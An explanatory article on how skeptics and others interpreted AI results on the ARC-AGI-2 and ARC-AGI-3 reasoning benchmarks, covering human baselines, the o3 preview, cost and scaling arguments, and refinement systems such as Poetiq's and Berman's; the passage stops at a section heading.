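# How skeptics read AI results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025–2026

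## What the ARC-AGI tests measure and who the skeptics are

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019. In each of its puzzles, the solver studies a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, makes the tests, runs prize competitions on them and verifies the scores of commercial systems. Every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI," in the words of the foundation's technical report,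 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The ARC-AGI tests matter in a debate about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn to predict text by training on enormous quantities of it. Some researchers expect larger models and longer training to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Skeptics doubt this, and for five years ARC-AGI was their clearest evidence, because people solved the puzzles with little trouble and language models failed nearly all of them. Then the scores rose steeply, and the skeptics had to decide what the earlier failures had shown.

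### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the claim that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill may have been written in by its programmers. Skill can also come from large amounts of training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, yet non-champions found reliable ways to defeat it within days of its opening to the public. It could also play only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with either prior knowledge or training data.

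He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

The definition has a formal side. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, a standard measure of how much information s contains. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that performs optimally on the practice material, and Sol the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

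GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

where the numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol with TrainSol as its input. If the practice solution already does the job, the numerator is close to nothing and so is the difficulty. If the practice solution is useless on the test, the ratio comes near one. A system earns more credit for skill where the difficulty is high, and less where it needed a great deal of knowledge or practice. No general method exists for computing H, and Chollet gave no figure for the generalization difficulty of his own puzzles. He listed that among their weaknesses.

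Others accept the idea but don't think it covers all of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, raises the more practical worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

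### How a grid task works

A puzzle that tests learning in Chollet's sense must be new to the solver and come with few examples, so that the solver can't acquire the skill by training on large amounts of data. It must also require very little prior knowledge. Chollet excluded language and facts about the world, and allowed only what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which he took to be close to inborn: objects hold together and persist, agents pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have symmetries and insides.

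Here is an invented task, much smaller than a real one. Each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Example 1        0 1 0        0 0 0
                 0 0 0   →    0 0 0
                 0 0 0        0 1 0

Example 2        0 0 0        0 0 0
                 2 0 0   →    0 0 0
                 0 0 0        2 0 0

Test             4 0 0
                 0 0 4   →    ?
                 0 0 0
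```

The first example fits several rules. The grid could turn upside down, the coloured cell could move down two rows, or it could fall to the bottom. The second example rules out the first two, because turning the grid over would leave the 2 where it was and moving it down two rows would push it off the edge. That leaves falling, so the answer has empty top and middle rows and a bottom row of 4 0 4. Most people see this at once, as a picture, while a language model usually receives the digits.

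Real tasks have about three examples on average and use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and an answer with even one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test grid, and ARC Prize now allows two.

Who has seen the tasks matters as much as what they contain. ARC Prize divides them into sets with different degrees of secrecy.

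| Set | Who can see the tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 25, for demonstration |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests over the internet | 100 | 55 |
| Private | ARC Prize and a very few partners; used for the competition | 100 | 55 |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to those servers, and it accepts a small risk that they will leak. Most of the scores that skeptics and enthusiasts argue over come from this set.

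*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing the second version of the test, describes flaws in the first. In the 2020 competition, the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through candidate programs. Nearly half the test may therefore have been solvable by a method that requires little intelligence. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden answers. In response, ARC-AGI-2 uses tasks that combine several interacting rules, apply one rule repeatedly, or define a symbol inside the puzzle and then use it. ARC-AGI-3 also requires agents to explore and work out the goals themselves, and scores them on how many actions they take compared with people.

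ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. These figures are the combined results of panels, but they appear beside models' scores as though one person had earned them. For ARC-AGI-2, 100% means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts; the average participant solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it.

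### The claim, and who makes it

The skeptics' core claim is that language models recall their training text and interpolate between pieces of it, but do not adapt to anything new. In their view, making the models larger gives them more to recall but does not teach them to adapt, so scale alone will not produce general intelligence. Early results on ARC-AGI-1 fit this claim well. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their models by a factor of more than 10,000, and the score rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, still maintains that "base" models, those that answer without a stage of step-by-step reasoning, cannot handle new tasks, even elementary ones.

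Five people's readings recur, and they are not a party.

Chollet is skeptical of scaling but expects new ideas to close the gap, above all program synthesis, in which software searches for a small program that fits the examples. The prize money is meant to speed up work on those ideas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks generalize well to cases resembling their training data and badly to other cases. He is at least as concerned about reliability and about what companies leave out of their demonstrations. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, likes ARC as a test and helped build a variant, ConceptARC. She asks whether a correct answer came from the abstraction the puzzle was meant to elicit. Alberto Romero is an essayist who comments in his newsletter, The Algorithmic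 Bridge. Yarrow Bouchard posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many participants expect AGI soon, and argues that they are mistaken.

Chollet's place on this list is awkward because ARC Prize chooses the tasks, decides which set-ups count as official, publishes the scores and then interprets them, often in Chollet's own words. Its April 2025 analysis of OpenAI's models appeared under the slogan "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions of the test as AI improves, so there will nearly always be a new test for models to fail. Chollet did give an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

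### The o3 preview of December 2024

The first serious challenge to the claim came before ARC-AGI-2 existed. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers). ARC Prize had tested a preview of o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and published the results the same day in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computation.

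In his post, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to novel tasks and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and that early tests suggested it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. He took the result as support for his own view of scaling. He argued that more computation spent on GPT-4 would never have produced it, and that o3 had a new mechanism, a search through possible chains of reasoning while answering.

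That last argument rested on a guess, because OpenAI had not said how o3 worked. Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) compared Chollet's account with that of Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could be a single language model running forward in the ordinary way. If Lambert was right, the change came from how OpenAI trained the model, and Chollet's summary, "architecture is everything", was too strong. Either way, the result was stronger evidence against the skeptics' broad claim, that language models cannot adapt to novelty, than against their narrow claim about enlarging base models.

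Critics first objected to o3's training. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that preparation. The day after the announcement, Marcus complained in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025* (2024) that outsiders could not try the system and that everything shown came from areas where a company can generate practice problems. In a second post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* (2024), he said that viewers would have thought o3 took the test without preparation, as a person does. He also faulted both OpenAI's graph and Chollet's for leaving out intermediate results from other groups, which made the jump look larger.

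This criticism is partly right. The missing control, a test of o3 without ARC training, would have been the most informative experiment, and Marcus reports that Chollet publicly agreed. But the training broke no rule, as Marcus conceded. Chollet's 2019 paper assumes that every test-taker has access to the public training tasks. The winners of the 2024 competition had trained on them far more heavily, with artificially multiplied examples, a practice that disappointed Mitchell at the time. The model could not have memorized the answers to hidden tasks from public ones, but it could have learned the kinds of transformations that ARC puzzles generally use. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much that helped.

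The other complaint was about effort. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that the higher score took 1,024 attempts and about 43 million words of output per task, close to the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, for puzzles that his ten-year-old could do in about four minutes. ARC Prize's count of 5.7 billion tokens (word fragments) over 100 tasks is consistent with his figure. The price is less certain, because o3 had no public price then and ARC Prize has twice revised its estimate. It now estimates $26 a task for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher, against roughly $5 for a human solver. The higher setting still costs about nine hundred times as much as a human, near the thousandfold that Marcus quoted.

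As Mitchell understood the procedure, o3 produced its 1,024 answers and submitted the most common one, rather than guessing until a grader accepted an answer. This works only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one. She first called this brute force, but later replaced the term with "heuristic search" because the model's training steers what it generates. The cost is still a real objection under Chollet's definition, since he meant efficiency to be the point, although his 2019 formula counts knowledge and practice and mentions computation only as a possible addition. The result at the lower setting is harder to dismiss than the one at the higher setting, because o3 scored 75.7% with six samples and $26 per task.

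Mitchell's main doubt was whether o3 had learned the concepts behind the puzzles. A network that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, so it had evidently not learned what a paddle was. She wanted o3 tested on variations of the puzzles it had solved. Nearly two years later, *PotARCin* (2026) examined much the same question about ARC-AGI-1, which reasoning models had almost saturated by then.

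OpenAI never sold the preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version and scored 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Marcus took the gap between the two versions' scores as a reason to distrust OpenAI's demonstrations altogether.

### Necessary and sufficient

Marcus's first post also distinguishes between necessary and sufficient conditions, and most later arguments depend on this distinction. Being at least 35, for example, is necessary for becoming president of the United States but nowhere near sufficient. Marcus wrote that passing ARC may be necessary for AGI but is certainly not sufficient, and he noted that Chollet had said the same.

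If he is right, a low score proves that a system is not AGI, while a high score removes only one reason for saying so. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats that score as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 is AGI. This inference is sound if passing the test is necessary for AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition passing is more or less necessary, since untrained people solve these puzzles.

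Besides disputing whether any system is AGI, skeptics used the low scores as evidence that language models cannot adapt to novelty and that scale will not help. Anyone who counted a score of 5% as evidence for that claim has to count 75.7% as evidence against it. Replying that a high ARC score was never sufficient for AGI does not address the claim about language models.

A skeptic can still say that the high score came from a shortcut. Chollet allowed for that possibility in 2019, when he called his hopes for the test "highly speculative" and compared them with the old belief that a machine able to play chess would have to think. The same argument applies to ARC's grids, because even if people need general intelligence to solve them, machines may not. But a skeptic who claims a shortcut needs evidence, either the score of a model without ARC training, which Marcus wanted, or performance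 on altered puzzles, which Mitchell wanted. In December 2024 nobody outside OpenAI had either for o3.

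## Scores near zero on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 preview. Work on it had begun in late 2021, but ARC Prize's announcement (2025) presented it as a test for reasoning models, which had just made large gains on ARC-AGI-1. Systems that had solved a third or a half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved at best 3 or 4 percent of the new ones. For a few months, skeptics again had a test that every language model failed.

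### How ARC Prize built the test

Before writing the new tasks, the designers looked at where reasoning models went wrong and found that they had trouble with symbols. In one example task from ARC Prize, coloured rectangles with holes work as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. On tasks like this, models looked for symmetries and reflections, and even noticed which parts connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

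Models also did badly when several rules interacted. One task requires the solver to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and put each into the hole that matches its shape. Other tasks repeat a step many times, and the place of each new object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work through the steps in order. In some tasks a rule changes with context, such as when shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. ARC Prize found that the same models could consistently discover and apply rules when a task had only one, or very few, covering the whole grid.

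The designers also removed every old task that an entry in the 2020 competition had solved, because those tasks had proved vulnerable to brute-force search. The final benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each.

To check that people could still do the puzzles, ARC Prize brought 407 volunteers into a conference room, at most 34 at a time, in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every task they solved. The volunteers came from many professions, and the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports no clear relationship between success and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-rated talent for puzzles. They made 13,405 attempts at the test grids of the candidate tasks and solved 62% of them, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. (*ARC-AGI-3*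 later put the average at about 300 seconds a task, against 30 for ARC-AGI-1. That is nearly twice the 2.7 minutes in the earlier paper.)

ARC-AGI-2 included a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within their first two tries. Two outside testers then worked through every task in the evaluation sets. The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore follows from how tasks were selected, and the figure would have been 100% however hard the tasks were, as long as two people met that standard on each one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a panel of ten experts had reached 100%, but the testers were members of the public and there was no fixed panel of ten.

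The average person is a fairer comparison for a single model. ARC Prize gave the average as 60% at launch. The technical paper later reported 66%, which counts every attempt equally, while averaging task by task gives 75%. These figures may understate what people can do when they try, because ARC Prize counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt. A volunteer who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on to an easier one to earn $5 was counted as having failed the first. However, removing tasks that hardly anyone solved raised the average.

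### The scores from March to June

The table shows the main results on the semi-private set. The human figure for ARC-AGI-1 comes from the public tasks instead.

| System | Reported in 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human tester | March | 64.2% | 60% |
| GPT-4.5, a plain language model | March | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model | March | 15.8% | 0.3% |
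| o3-mini, high setting | March | 35% | 0.0% |
| o1-pro | March | about 50% | 1% (estimate) |
| o3 preview, lower setting | March | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) |
| Released o3, low setting | April | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium setting | April | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, high setting | June | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | June | 35.7% | 8.6% |

The average person (first row) scored about four points lower on the new tasks, while the models lost nearly all their points. ARC Prize succeeded in finding puzzles that were harder for machines without being much harder for people.

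The o3 preview's 4% was an estimate, though headlines at the time treated it as a result. ARC Prize had not run the preview on all of ARC-AGI-2, so it extrapolated from the tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1. The same method suggested that the preview's higher setting might reach 15–20% at thousands of dollars a task. Both figures fit Chollet's December forecast that o3 could score below 30% on the new test.

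OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. Using information from OpenAI, ARC Prize listed how this model differed from the preview, which had scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 could take images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and used less computation for each answer. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, though the model had probably been exposed to some indirectly, since the public tasks are all over the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* (2025) adds that the released model was smaller.

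Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. Marcus had asked in December for a test of o3 without ARC training, and the released model partly provides one. If OpenAI's account is right, a reasoning model with no deliberate preparation scored 53% on puzzles where GPT-4o had scored 5%, so ARC training cannot explain all of the December jump. But the same model scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 53% to 2.9% is a better comparison than the drop from the preview's 75.7%, because the preview was a different system.

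At the high setting, both o3 and the smaller o4-mini mostly timed out. Of the 120 tasks, o3 answered 15 and got 6% of those right, while o4-mini answered 11 and got two right, or 18%. ARC Prize kept these runs off its leaderboard because the models finished the easier tasks first, which inflated the percentages. It did publish the figures on its own page with a warning, so someone could have cited them in April to argue that o4-mini was close to 20%.

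Scores near zero are also unsteady. The high setting of o3-mini scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the technical paper's table of 14 May. At the launch, The Decoder reported a score of zero for Google's Gemini 2, while eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (2025) reported 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 120 tasks, one more correct answer adds about 0.8 percentage points. The technical paper advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful, because chance and shallow tricks can produce them.

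If one treats the 120 tasks as a random sample of the puzzles ARC Prize might have written, a score of 2.9% is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 8%, and Claude Opus 4's 8.6% with about 5% to 15%. These ranges overlap, so ranking the models by their scores is close to guesswork, but no range comes near 60%.

### How ARC Prize read the scores

In June, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) described the results on ARC-AGI-2 as "common and complete failure" and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. ARC Prize's earlier argument had been about pre-training, in which developers make a model larger and train it on more text, and it considered that argument won when o3's preview appeared. By June it was arguing against the belief that a model would reach AGI if it could think for longer, by writing longer chains of reasoning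 or by running many chains and taking a vote.

There was some evidence against that belief. In June, OpenAI's o3-pro cost $7.55 a task, nine times as much as o3 at its high setting, but scored 4.9% to o3's 6.5%. ARC Prize had also argued, on its page for *ARC-AGI-2*, that the test would not be beaten by "log-linear scaling", in which each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. Its own estimates for the o3 preview support this. If the preview's two settings differed in computation by a factor of 172, as they had in December, the increase would have added 11 to 16 points on ARC-AGI-2, or five to seven points for each tenfold increase. Even at the higher rate, getting from 20% to 85%, the score that wins the competition's grand prize, would take about nine more tenfold increases, or a billion times the computation.

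That calculation assumes the model stays the same. A better-trained model starts with a higher score and may improve faster, and models were already getting better. The released o3 scored 6.5% at 83 cents a task, while ARC Prize had estimated that the preview version would score 4% at $200 a task, a cost it later revised down sharply.

"Complete failure" also overstates what ARC Prize measured. The technical paper counts only scores above 5% as a consistent signal, and four systems in the June table passed that threshold: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. In May, ARC Prize's summary of *ARC-AGI-2* had reported that no leading model had passed 5%. The first faint signal had therefore appeared within a month, but the June post describes it in words that would also fit scores of zero.

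ARC Prize also concluded from the low scores that the leading systems share common limitations. This is plausible, but the test's design weakens the evidence for it. The designers had written tasks to target the weaknesses of reasoning models, so uniformly low scores at launch are roughly what one would expect, whether those weaknesses were deep or shallow.

### Bouchard's post and the replies

Yarrow Bouchard drew the strongest conclusions in a 1 May post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Bouchard rejected Cowen's claim about o3 and called the score clear evidence that the best models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but added that a high score would not be evidence of general intelligence either. Bouchard compared this with hangman, where a model that can't play is far from AGI, but a later model isn't AGI just because it can.

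Bouchard also argued in the post that models were only somewhat better than two years earlier, that they would probably be only somewhat better in another two, and that many people would discover within five years that they had been wrong to expect AGI. As evidence, Bouchard claimed that progress was slow or absent on several problems that are easy for people: ARC-AGI-2, hangman, avoiding made-up facts, and reasoning about time and cause.

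Ben West, another member of the forum, replied that he had just played hangman with o4-mini and it had worked. Bouchard had asked the model to choose the word. It marked B as a wrong guess when the word was "butterfly", and in a second game it marked every vowel in "schmaltziness" as wrong. West then had the model choose the word too, and it worked again. They did not settle the matter. The exchange does show that o4-mini could play hangman, but not reliably. ARC-AGI-2 is much better evidence than hangman because every system gets the same tasks under the same rules.

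Bouchard also repeated Chollet's argument, from an August 2024 talk, that when a silly mistake becomes famous, companies train their models not to make it, but a slightly different question brings it back. That may well be true, and one can check it by asking such a question. Without that check, people can use the argument to discount any improvement in advance.

Most of the other replies came in January 2026, when scores had risen. Greg Colbourn objected to the 100% human score. He thought that if ARC Prize could pool the answers of 400 people, fairness required an "AI panel" as well. He was right about the 100%, but a panel of the spring 2025 models would still have scored below the average person's 60%. The scores of all eleven systems in ARC Prize's June table add up to 41%, so the panel could have reached that score only if no two systems had solved the same task, which is very unlikely.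 Bouchard had already used the 60% figure, to go easy on the models.

David Mathers, who has a doctorate from Oxford, could not solve one of the puzzles in a few minutes. ARC Prize had used that puzzle, the task with the coloured rectangles, as an example of something easy for humans. Mathers said that since he is a general intelligence, solving every ARC puzzle can't be necessary for being one. Bouchard then tried the task and also missed one of its rules, but he solved the next puzzle at once.

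Given Mathers's point, general intelligence can't require a perfect score, because no single person is known to have one. It might require a score near the human average over the whole set, and Mathers thought he would probably beat any AI on that measure. In spring 2025 the models scored more than fifty points below that average, so Bouchard's conclusion about o3 holds if a generally intelligent system would do about as well as ordinary people on unfamiliar puzzles.

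### Whether the critics claimed vindication

There is little evidence that well-known critics treated these scores as proof that they had been right. Marcus and Romero appear to have published nothing about the ARC-AGI-2 scores that spring. Mitchell focused on the o3 preview's high score on the first test. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, October 2025), on which she is the senior author, examines whether that score came from the abstractions that the puzzles' makers intended. Bouchard later recommended a talk in which Mitchell goes through simple mistakes that models make on ARC tasks, including ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but her list of mistakes is not an interpretation of the low scores.

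The low scores matched Chollet's December forecast, though he had seen early results on the test when he made it and was helping to choose the tasks. In its launch post, his foundation still credited systems like the o3 preview, which had produced the December result, with going from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence. It explained that ARC-AGI-1 detects whether a system has any fluid intelligence, while ARC-AGI-2 requires a high level of it at a low cost. On that account, a system can have some fluid intelligence and still score nearly zero on the new test.

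Bouchard's post came closest to claiming vindication. Knoop was milder, saying in comments The Decoder reported in April that ARC-AGI-2 had "a long way to go still" despite o3's efficiency.

### What a score near zero shows

A score at the bottom of a scale establishes that a system can't yet do the whole task. It reveals little about how much of the task the system can do, because everything short of success gets the same mark. Suppose that a puzzle takes five steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step spoils the grid. The chance of a correct answer is then p multiplied by itself five times:

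| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

A model that is right half the time at each step would score about the same as o3, and one that is right nine times in ten would score about the same as the average person. These per-step accuracies are invented, and real errors are not independent, but ARC-AGI-2 tasks do combine several steps, and each grid is marked entirely right or wrong. Under such a rule, steady improvement at each step can leave scores near zero for a long time before they rise sharply.

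The models may instead have lacked some ability altogether, such as treating a shape as a symbol, which would fit the spring scores equally well. In that case one of the five probabilities is zero, so the product stays zero however much the other four improve. ARC Prize's observations support both accounts. The models handled single rules well, which suggests that they had the parts and could not combine them, but their failures on symbols look more like a missing part. A total of 3% is not enough to tell which account is right, but scores on simpler tasks, each testing one step, might have been.

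ARC Prize was aware of part of this problem. In April it also ran the new models on ARC-AGI-1, because the older test separated them better. R1 and the released o3 were 37 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 but less than three points apart on ARC-AGI-2, so the new test alone showed little of the progress between them.

Bouchard is right that failure counts strongly against general intelligence, but wrong that success counts for nothing, though it may be weak evidence. Someone might give a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and think that a generally intelligent system would have a 95% chance of matching the average person on ARC-AGI-2 and a narrower system a 60% chance. If the system fails, their estimate that it is generally intelligent should drop to about 1.4%. If it succeeds, their estimate should rise to 15%. If they had given narrower systems only a 5% chance, success should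 raise their estimate to 68%. So the more confidently a skeptic said in 2025 that language models could not do these puzzles, the more a later success should raise their estimate.

The spring scores gave almost no information about how long the gap would last. A forecast needs a rate of change, and ARC-AGI-2 was only 38 days old when Bouchard cited it as an example of slow progress. Only ARC-AGI-1 had a history. OpenAI's GPT models had risen slowly on that test, from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, but the o3 preview reached 75.7% before the end of 2024. The makers had also set ARC-AGI-2 just beyond what models could do at the time, so a low first score was nearly certain and didn't show whether the next model would pass. Bouchard did not expect the gap to close quickly, and suggested that the best score might still be under 60% on 1 January 2026. A few days after that date, Colbourn returned to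 the thread to point out that it was 54%.

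## Refinement systems and the ARC-AGI-2 gains of late 2025

The 54% that Colbourn quoted in January 2026 was well above what any model had scored by itself two months earlier. One of the systems at that level came from Poetiq, a start-up that had not trained its own model. Its software has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples and asks for a better one. Without the software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Refinement systems like this one produced several of the highest ARC-AGI-2 scores between September 2025 and February 2026. Because the language model had found the rules of the puzzles only with the help of software that people had written, it was not obvious whether to credit the model or those people.

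### From a first guess to an answer

Each example in an ARC task includes its answer, so a solver can test a guessed rule on the examples before applying it to the test grid. A refinement system does this by calling a language model repeatedly.

The model first proposes a rule. The first version of Jeremy Berman's system, one of the best known, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 write each rule as a Python function, as he described in 2024 in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. For ARC-AGI-2 he switched to instructions in plain English. He explained in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the new transformations were often too complex to write as clean code.

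The program then applies the rule to the examples. If the rule is a Python function, a computer can run it directly and get the same result every time. Berman's program uses English instructions, which a computer can't run directly, so it gives them to another copy of the model to follow on each example as though that example were the test. The copy can make mistakes, so a good rule may get a low score.

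Berman's program scores a rule by how many examples it solves, with partial credit for the share of correct cells. It then shows the model the grid the rule produced, the correct grid and the differences between them. The AI company Imbue (2026) uses a similar system, which highlights the wrong cells and has the model describe the rule in words before writing any Python.

Berman's program can show the model its errors and ask it to correct a single rule or combine the best parts of several. Combining rules did not always help, because more than two often exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. The model starts with 30 rules for each puzzle. If none solves every example, it corrects the best five, and if that fails, it writes five more from a pool of the best, for a total of at most 40.

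Finally, the system has to choose its two attempts. Imbue's system submits the two best-scoring answers that differ from each other.

Here is an invented task, again much smaller than a real one:

```
Example 1        2 0 0 0        2 2 2 2
                 0 0 0 0   →    0 0 0 0

Example 2        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
                 3 0 5 0   →    3 3 5 0

Test             0 4 0 0   →    ?
                 6 0 1 0
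```

Suppose the model proposes in the first round that the first coloured cell in each row fills everything to its right. This rule solves Example 1. In Example 2 it gives a bottom row of 3 3 3 3 instead of 3 3 5 0, so six of the eight cells are right. The program sends both grids back with the last two cells of that row marked as wrong.

In the second round the model writes two revisions. In the first, the colour spreads until it meets any non-empty cell, and in the second, it spreads until it meets a 5. Both rules reproduce both examples perfectly, so they score the same, but they give different answers on the test. The bottom row is 6 6 1 0 under the first revision and 6 6 6 6 under the second. The system can submit both answers, one for each attempt. If a third rule had also fitted the examples and given a third answer, the system would have had to guess which two to submit.

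### The systems and their scores

In September 2025, Berman's system, which used xAI's reasoning model Grok 4, scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. He reported a previous best of 25%. Grok 4 alone scored about 16%, at $2 to $4 a task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. In his post, Berman gave a cost only for ARC-AGI-1, where the system scored 79.6% at $8.42 a task.

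Eric Pang's system appeared at about the same time. It wrote Python programs and stored the successful ones in a library so that, like a person, it could use what worked on one puzzle to solve later ones. The code documentation on Context7 describes ten programs per task, in two rounds of five, which is a quarter of Berman's maximum. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reported that Pang's system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and noted that Berman's cost more.

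Poetiq announced its result on 20 November 2025, the week Gemini 3 Pro came out. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a verified gain from 31% at $0.81 a task to 54% at about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) pointed out that this was also better and cheaper than Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough mode, which had scored 45% at $77.16. Poetiq said that the same software brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 a task.

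The highest score came from Johan Land, an independent researcher. ARC Prize announced on 3 February 2026 that his system had reached 72.9% at $38.99 a task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) lists the next-best verified scores at the time as about 54%, so his was the first verified score above the average person's 66%. His system cost more than twice the $17 a task that ARC Prize listed for its human panel.

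| System | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Task set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | Grok 4 | about 16% | Semi-private | $2–4 |
| Berman, September 2025 | Grok 4 | 29.4% | Semi-private | — |
| No refinement | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 |
| Poetiq, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | Semi-private | $30.57 |
| No refinement | GPT-5.2, extra-high setting | 52.9% | Semi-private | $1.90 |
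| Poetiq, December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high setting | 75% | Public | under $8 |
| Land, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | Semi-private | $38.99 |
| Land, own measurement | The same three | 76.1% | Public | $19.69 |
| NVARC, November 2025 | Its own trained models | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |

The two public-set scores deserve less weight than the others, since models may have trained on those tasks and Land tuned his system on them. Poetiq's 75% was also the company's own figure, though The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described it as well beyond human level. Land's system scored only three points lower on the hidden tasks, and part of that loss occurred because OpenAI's privacy mode, which ARC Prize uses to protect the tasks, prevented the model from running its code.

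The verified results also bear on ARC Prize's claim that nobody would beat ARC-AGI-2 by spending more on computation. Poetiq's system cost about 38 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro alone and scored 23 points higher, a gain of nearly 15 points for each tenfold increase in spending. ARC Prize's estimates for the o3 preview had implied a gain of only five to seven. Spending on a refinement loop evidently raised scores more than spending on the o3 preview's repeated sampling, though the underlying model had also improved.

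### How much of the gain came from refinement
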